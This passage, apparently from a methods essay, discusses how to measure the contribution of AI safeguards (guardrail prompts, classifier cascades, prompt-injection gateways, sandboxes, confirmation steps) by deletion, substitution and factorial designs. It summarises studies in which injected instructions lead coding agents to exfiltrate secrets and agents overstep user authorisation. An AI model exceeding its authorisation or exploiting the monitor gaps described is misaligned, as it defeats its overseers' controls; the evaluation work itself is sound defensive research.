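An instruction that a model saw in training can also affect the model after the instruction is removed. Latif and colleagues used this deliberately to make VibeThinker-3B safer. They trained it with a guardrail prompt on each request, which told the model to decide first whether the request was safe, then refuse if it was harmful and help if it was benign. They then tested the model without the guardrail, because people who download an open model may not use one.

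On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% before this training to 9.9% after it. The confidence interval for the reduction was 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points.

Suppose an evaluator now takes the retrained model and compares its answers with and without the guardrail prompt. The difference would show only what the prompt still adds when the model answers. Anything the model learned from the guardrail in training would be in both arms. To separate the two effects, the evaluator would need four conditions:

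| | Guardrail present in the test | Guardrail absent in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail present in training | Both effects | What the model kept from training |
| Guardrail absent in training | The effect of the prompt alone | Neither effect |

The study has no matched runs for the right-hand column, but it comes close with an exploratory run that left the guardrail out of training. In that run, 16.3% to 21.4% of responses were unsafe during the first 50 rounds. The 9.9% figure comes from round 150 of the main run, and Latif and colleagues warn against treating the two as a matched comparison.

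The guardrail may have helped, but other results in the study suggest that it wasn't enough by itself. Two other training methods used the same guardrail and ended at 13.8% and 15.2%, neither clearly different from the original 15.4%. One of them differed from the successful method only in lacking a term that keeps the weights close to their starting values. The study also ran each method only once and used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to give the rewards in training and to judge the final test.

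Outsiders usually don't know which instructions a commercial model saw in training. If a provider trained its model on prompts much like the shop's toxic-gas rule, deleting the rule could change very little. That would not show that such a rule is useless, since the model may refuse these requests partly because it was trained on similar rules.

The model's trained caution can also vary with its settings. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with the same weights and its "thinking" mode off and on. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model, though the 8B increase was not statistically significant. An evaluator who changes the thinking mode between arms, perhaps to save money, could mistake this difference for an effect of the instruction.

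### Helpful-only models as controls

The most direct way to test an instruction without the influence of trained refusals is to use a helpful-only model. Developers use these models in their own tests of dangerous capabilities, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving helpful-only models to government testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Most academic researchers and businesses don't have access to them.

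Suppose the shop's evaluator obtains one and tests the toxic-gas rule on both versions of the model, with the provider's filters off. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Refusals without the rule, of 100 | Refusals with the rule, of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96 | 97 | 1 point |
| Helpful-only | 5 | 70 | 65 points |

With only the standard model, the evaluator could not have told whether the rule was useless or the model gave too few harmful answers for the rule to make a difference. The results from the helpful-only model show that the rule can stop harmful answers.

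The usual objection is that a differently trained model differs in more than its refusals. Both arms of the test use the helpful-only model's weights, so this doesn't undermine the 65 points as a result about that model. It matters if the evaluator concludes that the rule would stop about 65 of 100 requests if the standard model's own refusals failed. That conclusion assumes the two models respond to instructions in the same way, and they may not. A model trained to follow requests might put a customer's demand ahead of the shop's rule, in which case the test understates the rule's effect in the standard model. It might instead follow every instruction more literally, including the rule, in which case the test overstates that effect.

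Related models can differ in many ways at once. Latif and colleagues compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3 built from the same base. One was trained to reason at length and the other to answer directly. On one benchmark, 7.6% of the reasoning version's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of the other's. They decline to attribute the gap to reasoning because the two versions also had different training data and objectives. A helpful-only model raises the same problem unless its developer says exactly how its training differed.

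The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber on advanced cybersecurity requests doesn't measure only Sol's refusals, because the specialist may also be more skilled.

An evaluator without a helpful-only model could use a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests, but it doesn't comply with everything either. The base version of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests on the same benchmark. A base model continues text rather than answering questions, so many of the remaining responses may have been useless rather than cautious. A weakly trained open model such as Mistral's does answer, but it differs from the shop's model in nearly every other respect.

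A helpful-only version of the same model is therefore the best of these controls, and evaluators can test how well it substitutes for the standard version. They can give both versions an instruction unrelated to safety, such as a limit of 50 words per answer, and count how often each follows it. They can also compare how the two answer harmless questions about cleaning products. If both versions follow the word limit equally often and answer the harmless questions equally well, it is more plausible that the toxic-gas rule would work similarly in both. If the helpful-only version ignores the word limit whenever a customer asks for a longer answer, it may be ignoring the safety rule for the same reason.

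## What "switched off" means for a safeguard inside an application

The shop can switch off a check in its own software, but not the provider's filter or the model's training. Application-side safeguards should therefore be the easiest to test, except that the software still has to do something with the requests the check would have screened.

Suppose the shop screens customers' messages in two steps. A cheap word filter blocks clearly dangerous messages, allows clearly harmless ones, and passes the doubtful ones to a reviewer, a language model that is slower and costs more. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. If an evaluator switches off the reviewer, the word filter still sets the doubtful messages aside, and the software can handle them in one of three ways:

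- It can fail open, which means letting them through.
- It can fail closed, which means blocking them.
- It can use a fallback, the path that its developers wrote for times when the reviewer is unavailable. The shop might send doubtful messages to an employee, for example.

If the software fails open, all the harmful messages among the doubtful ones get through, so the reviewer seems to have been stopping all of them. If it fails closed, none get through, so the reviewer seems to have added nothing to safety.

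Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade in Claude Code, a coding agent whose actions normally need the user's approval. In auto mode, classifiers approve actions instead. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifiers. For the rest, a first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The last row of the table is inferred from the design, not measured.

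| Second stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.4% | 17% |
| Off, and flagged actions blocked | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Off, and flagged actions allowed | 0% | 100% |

If the software blocks flagged actions when the second stage is switched off, that stage appears to make the software more convenient but somewhat less safe, whereas if the software allows them, the stage appears to stop 83% of the overreaching actions.

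### One classifier switched off in three ways

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured how much this choice can matter. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway between AI models and the tools they call, which their research group had built. It tries to block prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Early stages score each input by comparing it with known attack patterns. A small neural classifier, the arbitrator, then judges inputs with middling scores. If the result is still unclear, the gateway blocks the input unless a release rule lets it through.

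The researchers sent 25,000 prompts through the gateway, half of them attacks. With everything running, it caught 80.7% of the attacks and blocked 4.2% of the harmless prompts. The early stages passed 7,453 prompts to the arbitrator. The researchers then compared the normal results with those of five altered versions:

| Change to the arbitrator | Treatment of the 7,453 prompts | Decisions changed |
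|---|---|---|
| Off, fail-open | Allowed, subject to a later check | 674 |
| Off, fail-closed | Left unresolved, so blocked unless a release rule applies | 135 |
| Off, with BARBICAN's own fallback | Handled as if the verdict were "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "malicious" | Blocked | 12 |
| Verdict fixed at "benign" | Blocked unless a release rule applies | 140 |

The fail-open figure depends heavily on a part of the gateway other than the arbitrator. After the software marks all 7,453 prompts as allowed, a later check blocks 6,767 of them, leaving 686. The normal system releases 12 of the 7,453, so the difference is 674. All but one of these changes are for the worse.

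Under conventional reporting, the arbitrator would appear to stop more than 600 attacks in this test. With the fallback in use, removing the arbitrator would appear to improve BARBICAN slightly, because all 12 changes are attacks that the arbitrator had wrongly released. The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, although the classifier and the prompts are the same.

### Fixing the verdict instead

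The last two rows of the table are substitutions, in which the evaluator keeps the stage running but overwrites its verdict with a constant. This is easier than finding neutral text to replace a deleted instruction, because the verdict has only two possible values and the evaluator can try both.

Testing both constant verdicts, "malicious" and "benign", also shows the most that any arbitrator in that position could change. If a prompt has the same outcome under both, the verdict makes no difference to it. In BARBICAN, the outcomes differed for 152 prompts (12 + 140), about 0.6% of the total, all of them attacks.

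Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş use the term "admissible set" for the inputs that reach the stage and that a "benign" verdict can release. This set is often smaller than the set of all inputs that reach the stage, because the software may set further conditions for release.

Suppose the word filter sends the shop's reviewer 20 doubtful messages, 18 harmful and two harmless. As a precaution, the software releases a message only if the reviewer judges it harmless and it doesn't name a chemical. Five of the messages don't name a chemical, and all five are harmful. The two harmless messages are from parents asking about bleach, so the software blocks them whatever the reviewer decides. The reviewer makes one mistake, clearing one of the five messages that don't name a chemical.

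| Reviewer | Harmful messages released | Harmless messages released | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 1 | 0 | |
| Off, fail-open | 18 | 2 | 19 |
| Off, fail-closed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "harmful" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "harmless" | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The admissible set is the five messages that name no chemical. A reviewer that is always right does no better than one that always answers "harmful", because the only messages it could correctly approve are the two about bleach, and the software won't release those even with its approval.

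The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let a be the number of harmless inputs in the admissible set and h the number of harmful ones. Compared with always answering "harmful", a reviewer can gain correct decisions only by releasing harmless inputs, so it gains at most a. Compared with always answering "harmless", it can gain only by blocking harmful inputs, so it gains at most h. Therefore:

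largest possible gain over the better constant = min(a, h)

For the shop this is min(0, 5) = 0, and for BARBICAN it is min(0, 152) = 0. The rule assumes that one request doesn't affect how the software treats the next. BARBICAN has one exception to this assumption, a rule about users' reputations, but that rule changed at most one decision in the tests of the arbitrator.

### Why a better classifier barely helped

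The arbitrator turned out to be receiving garbled input, because the program that splits text into tokens was running with a setting meant for a different family of models. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the damage with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. The arbitrator's AUC was 0.39, and correcting the setting raised it to 0.86.

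After the arbitrator was repaired, BARBICAN as a whole got slightly worse. It caught 80.3% of the attacks, down from 80.7%, and blocked the same share of harmless prompts. The repaired arbitrator answered "benign" 2,747 times, up from 1,342. But 96.8% of the prompts that reached it were attacks, so even a decent classifier was usually wrong when it gave that answer. Every prompt it could release was an attack, so the extra "benign" verdicts could only let more attacks through. The gateway released 53 prompts on the repaired arbitrator's verdicts, up from 12.

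The researchers next put a stronger outside classifier, Prompt Guard 2, in the arbitrator's place. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts as benign, but the gateway released none of them. Only 16 of the 25,000 decisions changed, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers put the same classifier in an earlier stage, which helps decide which prompts go to the arbitrator, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts.

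A second test set suggests that this result reflects the release rules as well as the high share of attacks among the doubtful prompts. Of its 2,003 records, 323 reached the arbitrator, and fewer than half of those were attacks. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labelled 114 of the 323 as harmless, but BARBICAN still blocked all 114.

BARBICAN's gateway caught only 31% of the attacks in the second set, while Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78% with about the same share of false alarms. The project's own generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts in the main benchmark, which may make the gateway look better than it is. Both facts weaken any claim about how well BARBICAN works, but not the finding that its arbitrator had almost no influence.

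A stage can lose its influence because of a change elsewhere in the software. In an older version of BARBICAN, 18,830 prompts reached the arbitrator, and a "benign" verdict could release 3,309 harmless ones. The token fault was easy to notice in that version, because it raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 43% to 65%. Later the developers cleaned up a memory of stored attack patterns in another stage. That was a great improvement overall, but afterwards there were no harmless prompts left that the arbitrator could release. From then on the fault hardly showed in the gateway's results. (The researchers reran the old versions with the current arbitrator, so this is a reconstruction of the project's history.)

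### Where the two tests agree

Deleting the safeguard doesn't always give misleading results. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade from public classifiers, with Prompt Guard 2 as the first stage and Llama Guard 3 as the arbitrator. Of the same 25,000 prompts, 3,541 reached the arbitrator, and about half of those were attacks. The admissible set had 1,231 harmless prompts and 778 attacks, so the arbitrator could gain at most 778 correct decisions over the better constant, and Llama Guard 3 gained 519.

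In this cascade, switching the arbitrator off changed 2,253 decisions if the software failed open and 1,288 if it failed closed. Fixing the arbitrator's verdict changed 1,288 or 721, depending on the verdict. An evaluator would conclude from any of these figures that the arbitrator matters. Such measurements can mislead when the early stages pass on almost nothing but attacks, or when the release rules are strict. Once attacks made up 97% of the doubtful prompts, no arbitrator could have gained more than 80 decisions out of 3,000.

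The second stage of Claude Code's auto mode also has plenty of influence, because it can release any action that the first stage flags. A perfect second stage would block no ordinary actions and miss only the 6.6% of overreaching actions that the first stage let through. Anthropic therefore has good reason to keep improving the second stage, whereas BARBICAN's developers would have to change the release rules first.

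The constants can serve as a routine check on a cascade. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş deliberately broke their simulated cascade at 42 different settings, so that no "benign" verdict could release anything. Comparing the cascade with the constants detected the fault at all 42 settings. Comparing the whole system's accuracy before and after detected it at 20, and monitoring the classifier's AUC detected it at none, since the classifier itself hadn't changed. When they instead introduced a fault inside the classifier by reversing its scores, monitoring the AUC detected it at 36 settings and the constants at 31.

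Developers rarely publish what readers need to interpret a deletion. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection. For 16 of these, developers measured components' contributions by removing or isolating the components. They clearly stated what happened to the traffic of a deleted stage for only one defence, and partly stated it for another three. None of the developers reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks, and none tried a constant verdict.

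The 19 come from keyword searches and a documented search with fixed criteria, so they don't necessarily represent the field. The criticism also applies to some more than others. In seven, a later stage handles only the inputs that an earlier one flags or finds uncertain, as in BARBICAN. In six, every stage checks all the inputs meant for it, so deleting a stage doesn't leave cases undecided.

In SafeHarness, one of the seven, the design prevents a language model stage from affecting which inputs are flagged. The code flags an input if either a text-pattern check or the model finds a problem, but it sends the model only inputs that the pattern check has already caught. The model also rewrites the text that goes on to the agent, which may be useful, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş couldn't measure that because they read the code without running the full system.

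### A sandbox that came with other safeguards

An evaluator who switches off an agent's whole sandbox can unintentionally switch off something else with it. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, gave a coding agent small tasks in which some of the files it read contained malicious instructions, such as to send a file of secrets to an outside service. In their main pilot, they ran seven attack scenarios twice in each arm. The agent did harm in 7 of 14 runs with no controls and in none of 14 with the sandbox.

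The sandbox cut off the network and made protected files read-only. But the arm with the sandbox also had pre-checks in the test software that could refuse a forbidden write or web request before it reached the sandbox. The log recorded these refusals under the sandbox's name. The drop from seven harmful runs to none is therefore the combined effect of the sandbox and the pre-checks.

The same is true of the failures on harmless runs. The agent failed two of eight such runs in the sandbox arm, and both required an upload. The sandbox would have blocked those uploads, but the pre-checks may have stopped them first.

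In every arm, including the baseline, the agent ran inside an outer container, another closed-off environment. Singh and Srinivasa rightly don't attribute any of the differences between arms to this container. The differences show what the other controls add for an agent already in a container.

An earlier pilot by the same researchers, with similar totals, lists the results by scenario:

| Scenario | Harmful runs, no controls | Harmful runs, sandbox and pre-checks |
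|---|---|---|
| Secret theft through a README file | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Secret theft in stages | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Secret sent to a permitted service | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Protected file changed by a shell command | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Three other scenarios | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Six of the 14 harmless results in the sandbox arm come from scenarios that had no effect even without controls, so they can't count as successes for the sandbox. Of the remaining eight runs, seven were harmful at baseline and none were harmful in the sandbox arm.

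The network block also can't account for all eight, because two involved a change to a protected file, which has nothing to do with the network. So the evidence on secrets leaving the machine is a drop from five harmful runs out of six to none out of six, and the pre-checks may have contributed to that drop.

Singh and Srinivasa ran two further studies that better isolate the sandbox's effect. In one, malicious instructions led the agent to write to a protected file through an alias, a second name for the same file. The pre-checks tested only the name, so these writes got past them. The file changed in the arms without a sandbox, but the sandbox denied the write in the arms that had one. The protection clearly came from the read-only setting, at least for the files tested.

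The other study used OpenShell, an existing sandbox program, and left out the pre-checks on the agent's ordinary route to files and the network. OpenShell also ran in the baseline, with a policy that allowed nearly everything. This is close to a substitution, since only the sandbox's rules change. Harmful runs fell from 10 of 12 to none of 12, and successful harmless runs fell from four of four to two of four. The two of those 12 runs that caused no harm at baseline again came from a scenario that never worked. The change in the other ten can be attributed to the restrictive policy, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of its network block from that of its file restrictions.

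All these studies used one small local model, attacks the researchers wrote themselves, and two repeats of each run. They are more useful for understanding what a sandbox comparison measures than for estimating how much a sandbox reduces harm.

### Layers that nobody can switch off

Some safeguards are built so deeply into an application that an evaluator can't disable them for a test. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an AI assistant in business software that several organisations share. In the arm they call "unconstrained AI", they switched off three safeguards together:

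- a filter that hides actions the user isn't allowed to take
- a check for missing or invalid details
- a step that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions

The code that reads and writes the database still confined every request to the user's own organisation and workspace. The switches couldn't turn that code off, so Sohail and Haider left it out of their ablation, and their results don't show how much it contributes.

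The assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks with the three safeguards and 17 without them. Without them, it also changed the wrong record twice and attempted three unauthorised actions, which the application's own authorisation checks stopped. The six-task difference is the joint effect of the three safeguards in an application that had others. Sohail and Haider left testing each safeguard separately to future work.

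The three switches also don't all work the same way. The confirmation switch approves every action automatically, while the invalid-details switch skips the whole check, including the error messages that told the model which details were missing. Sohail and Haider found that those messages had helped the model correct itself, so some of the lost tasks may result from the lack of feedback rather than the lack of protection. An evaluator could test this by keeping the messages but letting the action go ahead.

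Sohail and Haider argue that removing the application's own protections would give the model direct access to the database, which isn't a realistic baseline. That seems right. No business would run the assistant that way, so an estimate of what the database restrictions prevent would have little practical use. Keeping the restrictions in both arms and reporting that they were there is enough.

### When deletion is the right test

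A team that is thinking of removing a stage could fairly object to the case for substitution. The team wants to know what will happen when it takes the arbitrator out, and it doesn't plan to ship a product in which the arbitrator always answers "malicious".

Deletion is the right test for them, provided that the test handles the stage's traffic as the product would without that stage. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that watches for attacks on AI agents at Uber. A quick first stage dismisses sessions that look clearly harmless and passes the rest to a slower agent, which can inspect source code and company policies. In the version without the first stage, everything goes to the slower agent. This is the only defence in the survey whose paper clearly states where the traffic goes.

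| | With the first stage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 66.7% | 80.5% |
| False alarms on 260 harmless tasks | 0 | 2 |
| Cost per task | $0.024 | $0.031 |
| Average time per task | 18.5 seconds | 28.1 seconds |

Li and colleagues designed the first stage to pass on anything doubtful, but it seems to dismiss some real attacks. The gap in detection is only five or six of the benchmark's 42 attacks. Even so, a company can use these figures to decide whether the extra detections are worth the extra cost and delay. Fixing the first stage's verdict at "suspicious" would send the same sessions to the slower agent, but the company would still pay for the first stage.

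A deletion could also help BARBICAN's team decide whether to keep the arbitrator. If they plan to block every doubtful prompt once it is gone, the relevant figure is 12 changed decisions. All 12 are additional attacks caught, so on this benchmark they could drop the arbitrator and save the cost of running it. The figure of 674 applies only if they plan to let doubtful prompts through to the later check. Deletion with the fallback also shows what would happen if the arbitrator crashed.

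Deleting the stage is a poor way to judge whether improving it would be worthwhile. A team that saw only the fail-open result might spend months improving the arbitrator because it appeared to stop more than 600 attacks. With the results for the two constants, the team would have seen that even an improved arbitrator could do no better than a program that always answers "malicious".

The effect of removing a stage also depends on the mix of traffic in the test. Attacks make up about 14% of the tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and the first stage settles 41% of all tasks by itself. Most attacks are much rarer in Uber's real traffic. If the first stage settles a larger share of that traffic, removing it would raise the bill by more than the 29% measured in the benchmark.

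## Why the contributions of several safeguards do not add up

Suppose the shop's assistant has two safeguards, a filter and a reviewer, and each would stop the same 80 of 100 harmful requests on its own. The other 20 get past both. Removing either safeguard alone changes nothing, as with the overlapping rules in the shop's prompt. If the shop removed both, and the model never refused a request itself, all 100 would get through.

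Let Y11 be the number of requests stopped with both safeguards, Y10 the number with only the filter, Y01 with only the reviewer, and Y00 with neither. Here the first three are 80 and the last is 0. There are several ways to describe what the filter contributes:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | Y11 − Y01 | 0 | What does the shop lose if it drops the filter and keeps the reviewer? |
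| Addition effect | Y10 − Y00 | 80 | What does the filter give a shop that has neither? |
| Interaction | Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 | −80 | How far is the joint effect from the sum of the two addition effects? |
| Shapley average | Mean of the removal and addition effects | 40 | How much credit for the 80 should the filter get? |

The interaction is also the removal effect minus the addition effect, so the two effects are equal only if the interaction is zero. Sohail and Haider plan to test their three safeguards separately. These tests would measure removal effects, so two overlapping safeguards could both score close to zero.

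The Shapley average comes from game theory. *Compositional RL*, a 2026 paper on teams of language models, describes calculating it by assembling the group one member at a time, recording how much each member adds when it joins, and averaging over every possible order. The filter adds 80 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its average is 40, as is the reviewer's. The Shapley average is the only rule under which the shares sum to the group's total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and shares add up when two scoring systems are combined. It is a reasonable way to divide credit but a poor guide to what to remove, because adding or removing the filter changes the total by either 80 or nothing, never by 40.

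Interactions can also be positive. Suppose one safeguard labels text from outside websites as untrusted, and another blocks any order that results from labelled text. Neither stops anything alone, but together they stop 80 of 100 harmful orders. Removing either one lets those 80 through, so each has a removal effect of 80. Adding the two effects gives 160, twice the number of orders the safeguards actually stopped.

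Some safeguards in real systems overlap, even ones with different purposes. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), refusal rules alone removed all 12 jailbreak findings from a security test. A separate set of limits on tokens, model choice and request rate also removed all 12 on its own, so with either set in place, the other had no jailbreak findings left to remove. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) found less overlap among three defences. Each caught some attacks that the other two missed, so the combination did better than any one of them.

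### Adding safeguards one step at a time

Developers often report a ladder, in which they add safeguards one by one and list the gain at each step. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, did this with software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. The software checks each call before it goes out and edits the data that comes back. A trial counted as protected if no protected data reached the agent, no exact protected value appeared in its answer, and no forbidden change went through. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had written data-handling rules in its prompt throughout:

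| Controls in place | Trials protected | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rules only | 38.1% | |
| Add record controls, which deny calls or filter out whole records | 46.7% | 8.6 points |
| Add field stripping, which deletes sensitive fields | 69.4% | 22.7 points |
| Add masking of field values and a guard on changes to data | 88.6% | 19.2 points |
| Add pattern masking, which hides credentials in the remaining text | 100% | 11.4 points |

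The gain from each safeguard depends on what was already in place, so these gains don't show that field stripping is worth twice as much as pattern masking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 30 unprotected trials, ten leak only a sensitive field, ten leak only a credential in ordinary text, and ten leak both. If the developers add field stripping first, it protects ten trials, and pattern masking then protects the other 20. In the reverse order, pattern masking protects ten and field stripping 20. The order matters because a trial with both leaks is protected only once both controls are in place, so it counts toward the gain of whichever control was added second.

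Overlap has the opposite effect. If a credential sits inside a sensitive field, either control can hide it, and the gain is counted toward whichever control is added first. Both situations can occur in the same set of tasks, so the published ladder can't show how the gains would change in another order. Its four steps can be added in 24 orders and form 16 combinations, of which the ladder tests five. The third step also adds two controls at once, so their separate gains are unknown even in this order.

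The ranking is also unstable. The tasks came in families of related scenarios, and the percentages above give larger families more weight. When Millstone and colleagues weighted every family equally, field stripping lowered the failure rate by 9.9 percentage points and pattern masking by 11.5. The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped.

A ladder is still the right report for a company that plans to add these controls in this order and wants to know when to stop, but it doesn't measure how much each control contributes in general.

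The same study includes a small experiment without this limitation. It ran Sonnet with and without the prompt rules, and with and without the full set of controls. The controls cut failures from 59.5% to 1.0% without the rules and from 61.9% to zero with them. The estimated interaction, with families weighted equally, was 0.2 points, but its confidence interval ran from −12.3 to 12.7, so the rules and controls might well interact. Because the controls alone brought failures down to 1.0%, adding the rules could lower them by at most one more point.

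### When one layer makes another worse

Overlapping safeguards waste effort, but some combinations do damage. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations from a library of documents in which attackers had planted false passages. One safeguard, the document filter, withheld passages from documents that weren't on an approved list. Another, the answer check, withheld an answer unless the cited passages confirmed it.

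| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Questions refused | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Document filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |

These figures cover only the questions that the attackers had targeted. The two safeguards together allow the fewest successful attacks, but they also yield fewer correct answers than no safeguards. The document filter raises the share of correct answers by 43.5 points when used alone but by only 14.8 when added to the answer check. The answer check lowers the share by 37.5 points when used alone and by 66.2 when added to the filter, because the filter produces many correct answers that the check then withholds. In the main set of runs, the check never found that a passage contradicted an answer, and it withheld answers only because it couldn't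 confirm them.

The interaction in correct answers is 14.8 − 43.5, or −28.7 points. An evaluator who tested the filter only alongside the answer check would have measured about a third of the effect it has without the check.

Safeguards that developers train into a model can also conflict. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied pairs of training methods to six small open models, one method after the other. Each method was meant to improve safety, privacy or fairness, and the two in a pair had different aims. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second method achieved its aim but weakened the protection from the first. Each pair had only one training run, so some of the 57 may be noise.

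The order of the safeguards mattered here too. On a small Llama model, applying the privacy method RMU after DPO reversed 31% of DPO's safety gain. When DPO came second, it slightly strengthened RMU's privacy protection. A Shapley average can't fix this, because it assumes that the result depends only on which safeguards are present and that their order affects only how credit is divided among them. With training, the two orders produce different models, so Y11, the outcome with both safeguards, has no single value, and an evaluator has to treat the two orders as separate arms.

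### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of safeguards. If each safeguard can be on or off, k safeguards need 2ᵏ arms, so two need four arms, three need eight, and ten need 1,024. He's study was a full factorial with eight arms, since it also included a third safeguard that checked the assistant's database of relationships. Each safeguard was on in four arms and off in four otherwise identical arms, which gave four measurements of its effect. The document filter's effects were 43.5, 39.4, 14.8 and 9.7 points, and their mean, 26.9 points, is its main effect. The third safeguard's effects ranged from −2.8 to 2.8 points, less than the variation between repeated runs with no safeguards.

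A full factorial also supplies everything needed for a Shapley average, which *TokenShapley* (2025) notes requires a result for every possible subset.

The number of arms soon becomes a problem. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, built a simulated nuclear control room in which a team of AI agents runs the plant while attackers send it messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function. The software has ten guardrails that an evaluator can switch on separately, with a few dependencies between them, and an optional AI safety adviser. Testing all 1,024 guardrail combinations with 72 attack sessions each would take 73,728 sessions, for one model in one scenario. Lee and colleagues ran only two settings, no guardrails and all ten, each with and without the adviser. These are the success rates of attacks that began with the plant running normally:

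| Safeguards | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| All ten guardrails | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Safety adviser | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the guardrails alone cut the attack success rate by 5.6 points, the adviser alone by 8.3, and the two together by 25. With Claude Haiku 4.5, each helps a little alone, but the plant does worse with both than with neither. One possible reason for the difference is that the adviser runs on the same model as the rest of the team. Lee and colleagues found that the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser vetoed, so the adviser is effectively a different safeguard with each model.

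Both patterns could be due to chance. The interactions are about 11 and 15 points, with standard errors of about 9 and 11 points at roughly 72 sessions per arm. An interaction is harder to estimate than a single difference because it combines the noise of four arms. In a second scenario, which starts with an accident, attacks on the Claude team succeeded 33.3% of the time with both safeguards and 40.8% with neither, so the harm from combining them did not recur.

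The experiment also can't isolate the effect of each of the ten guardrails. One of them might produce all of the benefit, or one might be harmful and hide the benefits of the others.

### What a fraction of the arms can still show

Evaluators can save effort by running a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, calls a design with half the arms a half-fraction. The saving has a price, which three safeguards are enough to illustrate. Suppose the shop's filter and reviewer still stop the same 80 requests, and an instruction does nothing. The evaluator runs four of the eight combinations:

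| Instruction | Filter | Reviewer | Requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | Off | 80 |
| Off | Off | On | 80 |
| On | On | On | 80 |

Although every safeguard is on in two arms and off in two, an evaluator with only these four arms can't distinguish the instruction's effect from the interaction between the filter and the reviewer. Statisticians call two such effects aliased. The arms with the instruction stop 40 harmful requests on average, and the arms without it stop 80, so the useless instruction appears to let 40 more through.

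Larger designs can avoid this mistake. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an AI agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that no main effect is aliased with an interaction between two components. But the interactions between pairs are still aliased with one another. An evaluator who used this design on four safeguards might find an overlap without knowing whether it was between the first two or the last two. *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs*, a statistics text, gives an example with five factors in 16 runs, where the interaction between factors B and C is identical in every run to the one between D and E.

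With five safeguards, a better choice of 16 arms separates all main effects and pairwise interactions from one another. With ten safeguards, as in NRT-Bench, standard designs do this with 128 arms. Those with 32 arms separate the main effects from the pairwise interactions, but not the interactions from one another.

All these designs assume that interactions among three or more factors are small. Connor and Young (1961) state this assumption in *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels*. When it holds, an experiment needs far fewer runs. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* notes that a full design with eight factors needs 256 runs. These yield eight main effects, 28 interactions between pairs, and 219 interactions among three or more factors that are usually unimportant.

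The assumption that interactions among three or more features are negligible is plausible for some AI systems. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from documents. One feature improved quality by 0.29 on its own but by only about 0.06 when another feature was also present. However, no interaction among three or four features was distinguishable from zero.

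Overlapping safeguards are a less favourable case. If three safeguards all stop the same 80 requests, any one of them stops 80, and so does any combination. The interaction between any two is −80 when the third is off and zero when it is on. The three-way interaction is the difference between those figures, 80 requests, which is as large as the effect of any safeguard alone. An evaluator who suspects that several safeguards catch the same requests should therefore be reluctant to test only a small fraction of the combinations. It would be safer to keep some safeguards on in every arm and test all combinations of the rest.

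### Predicting a stack from separate tests

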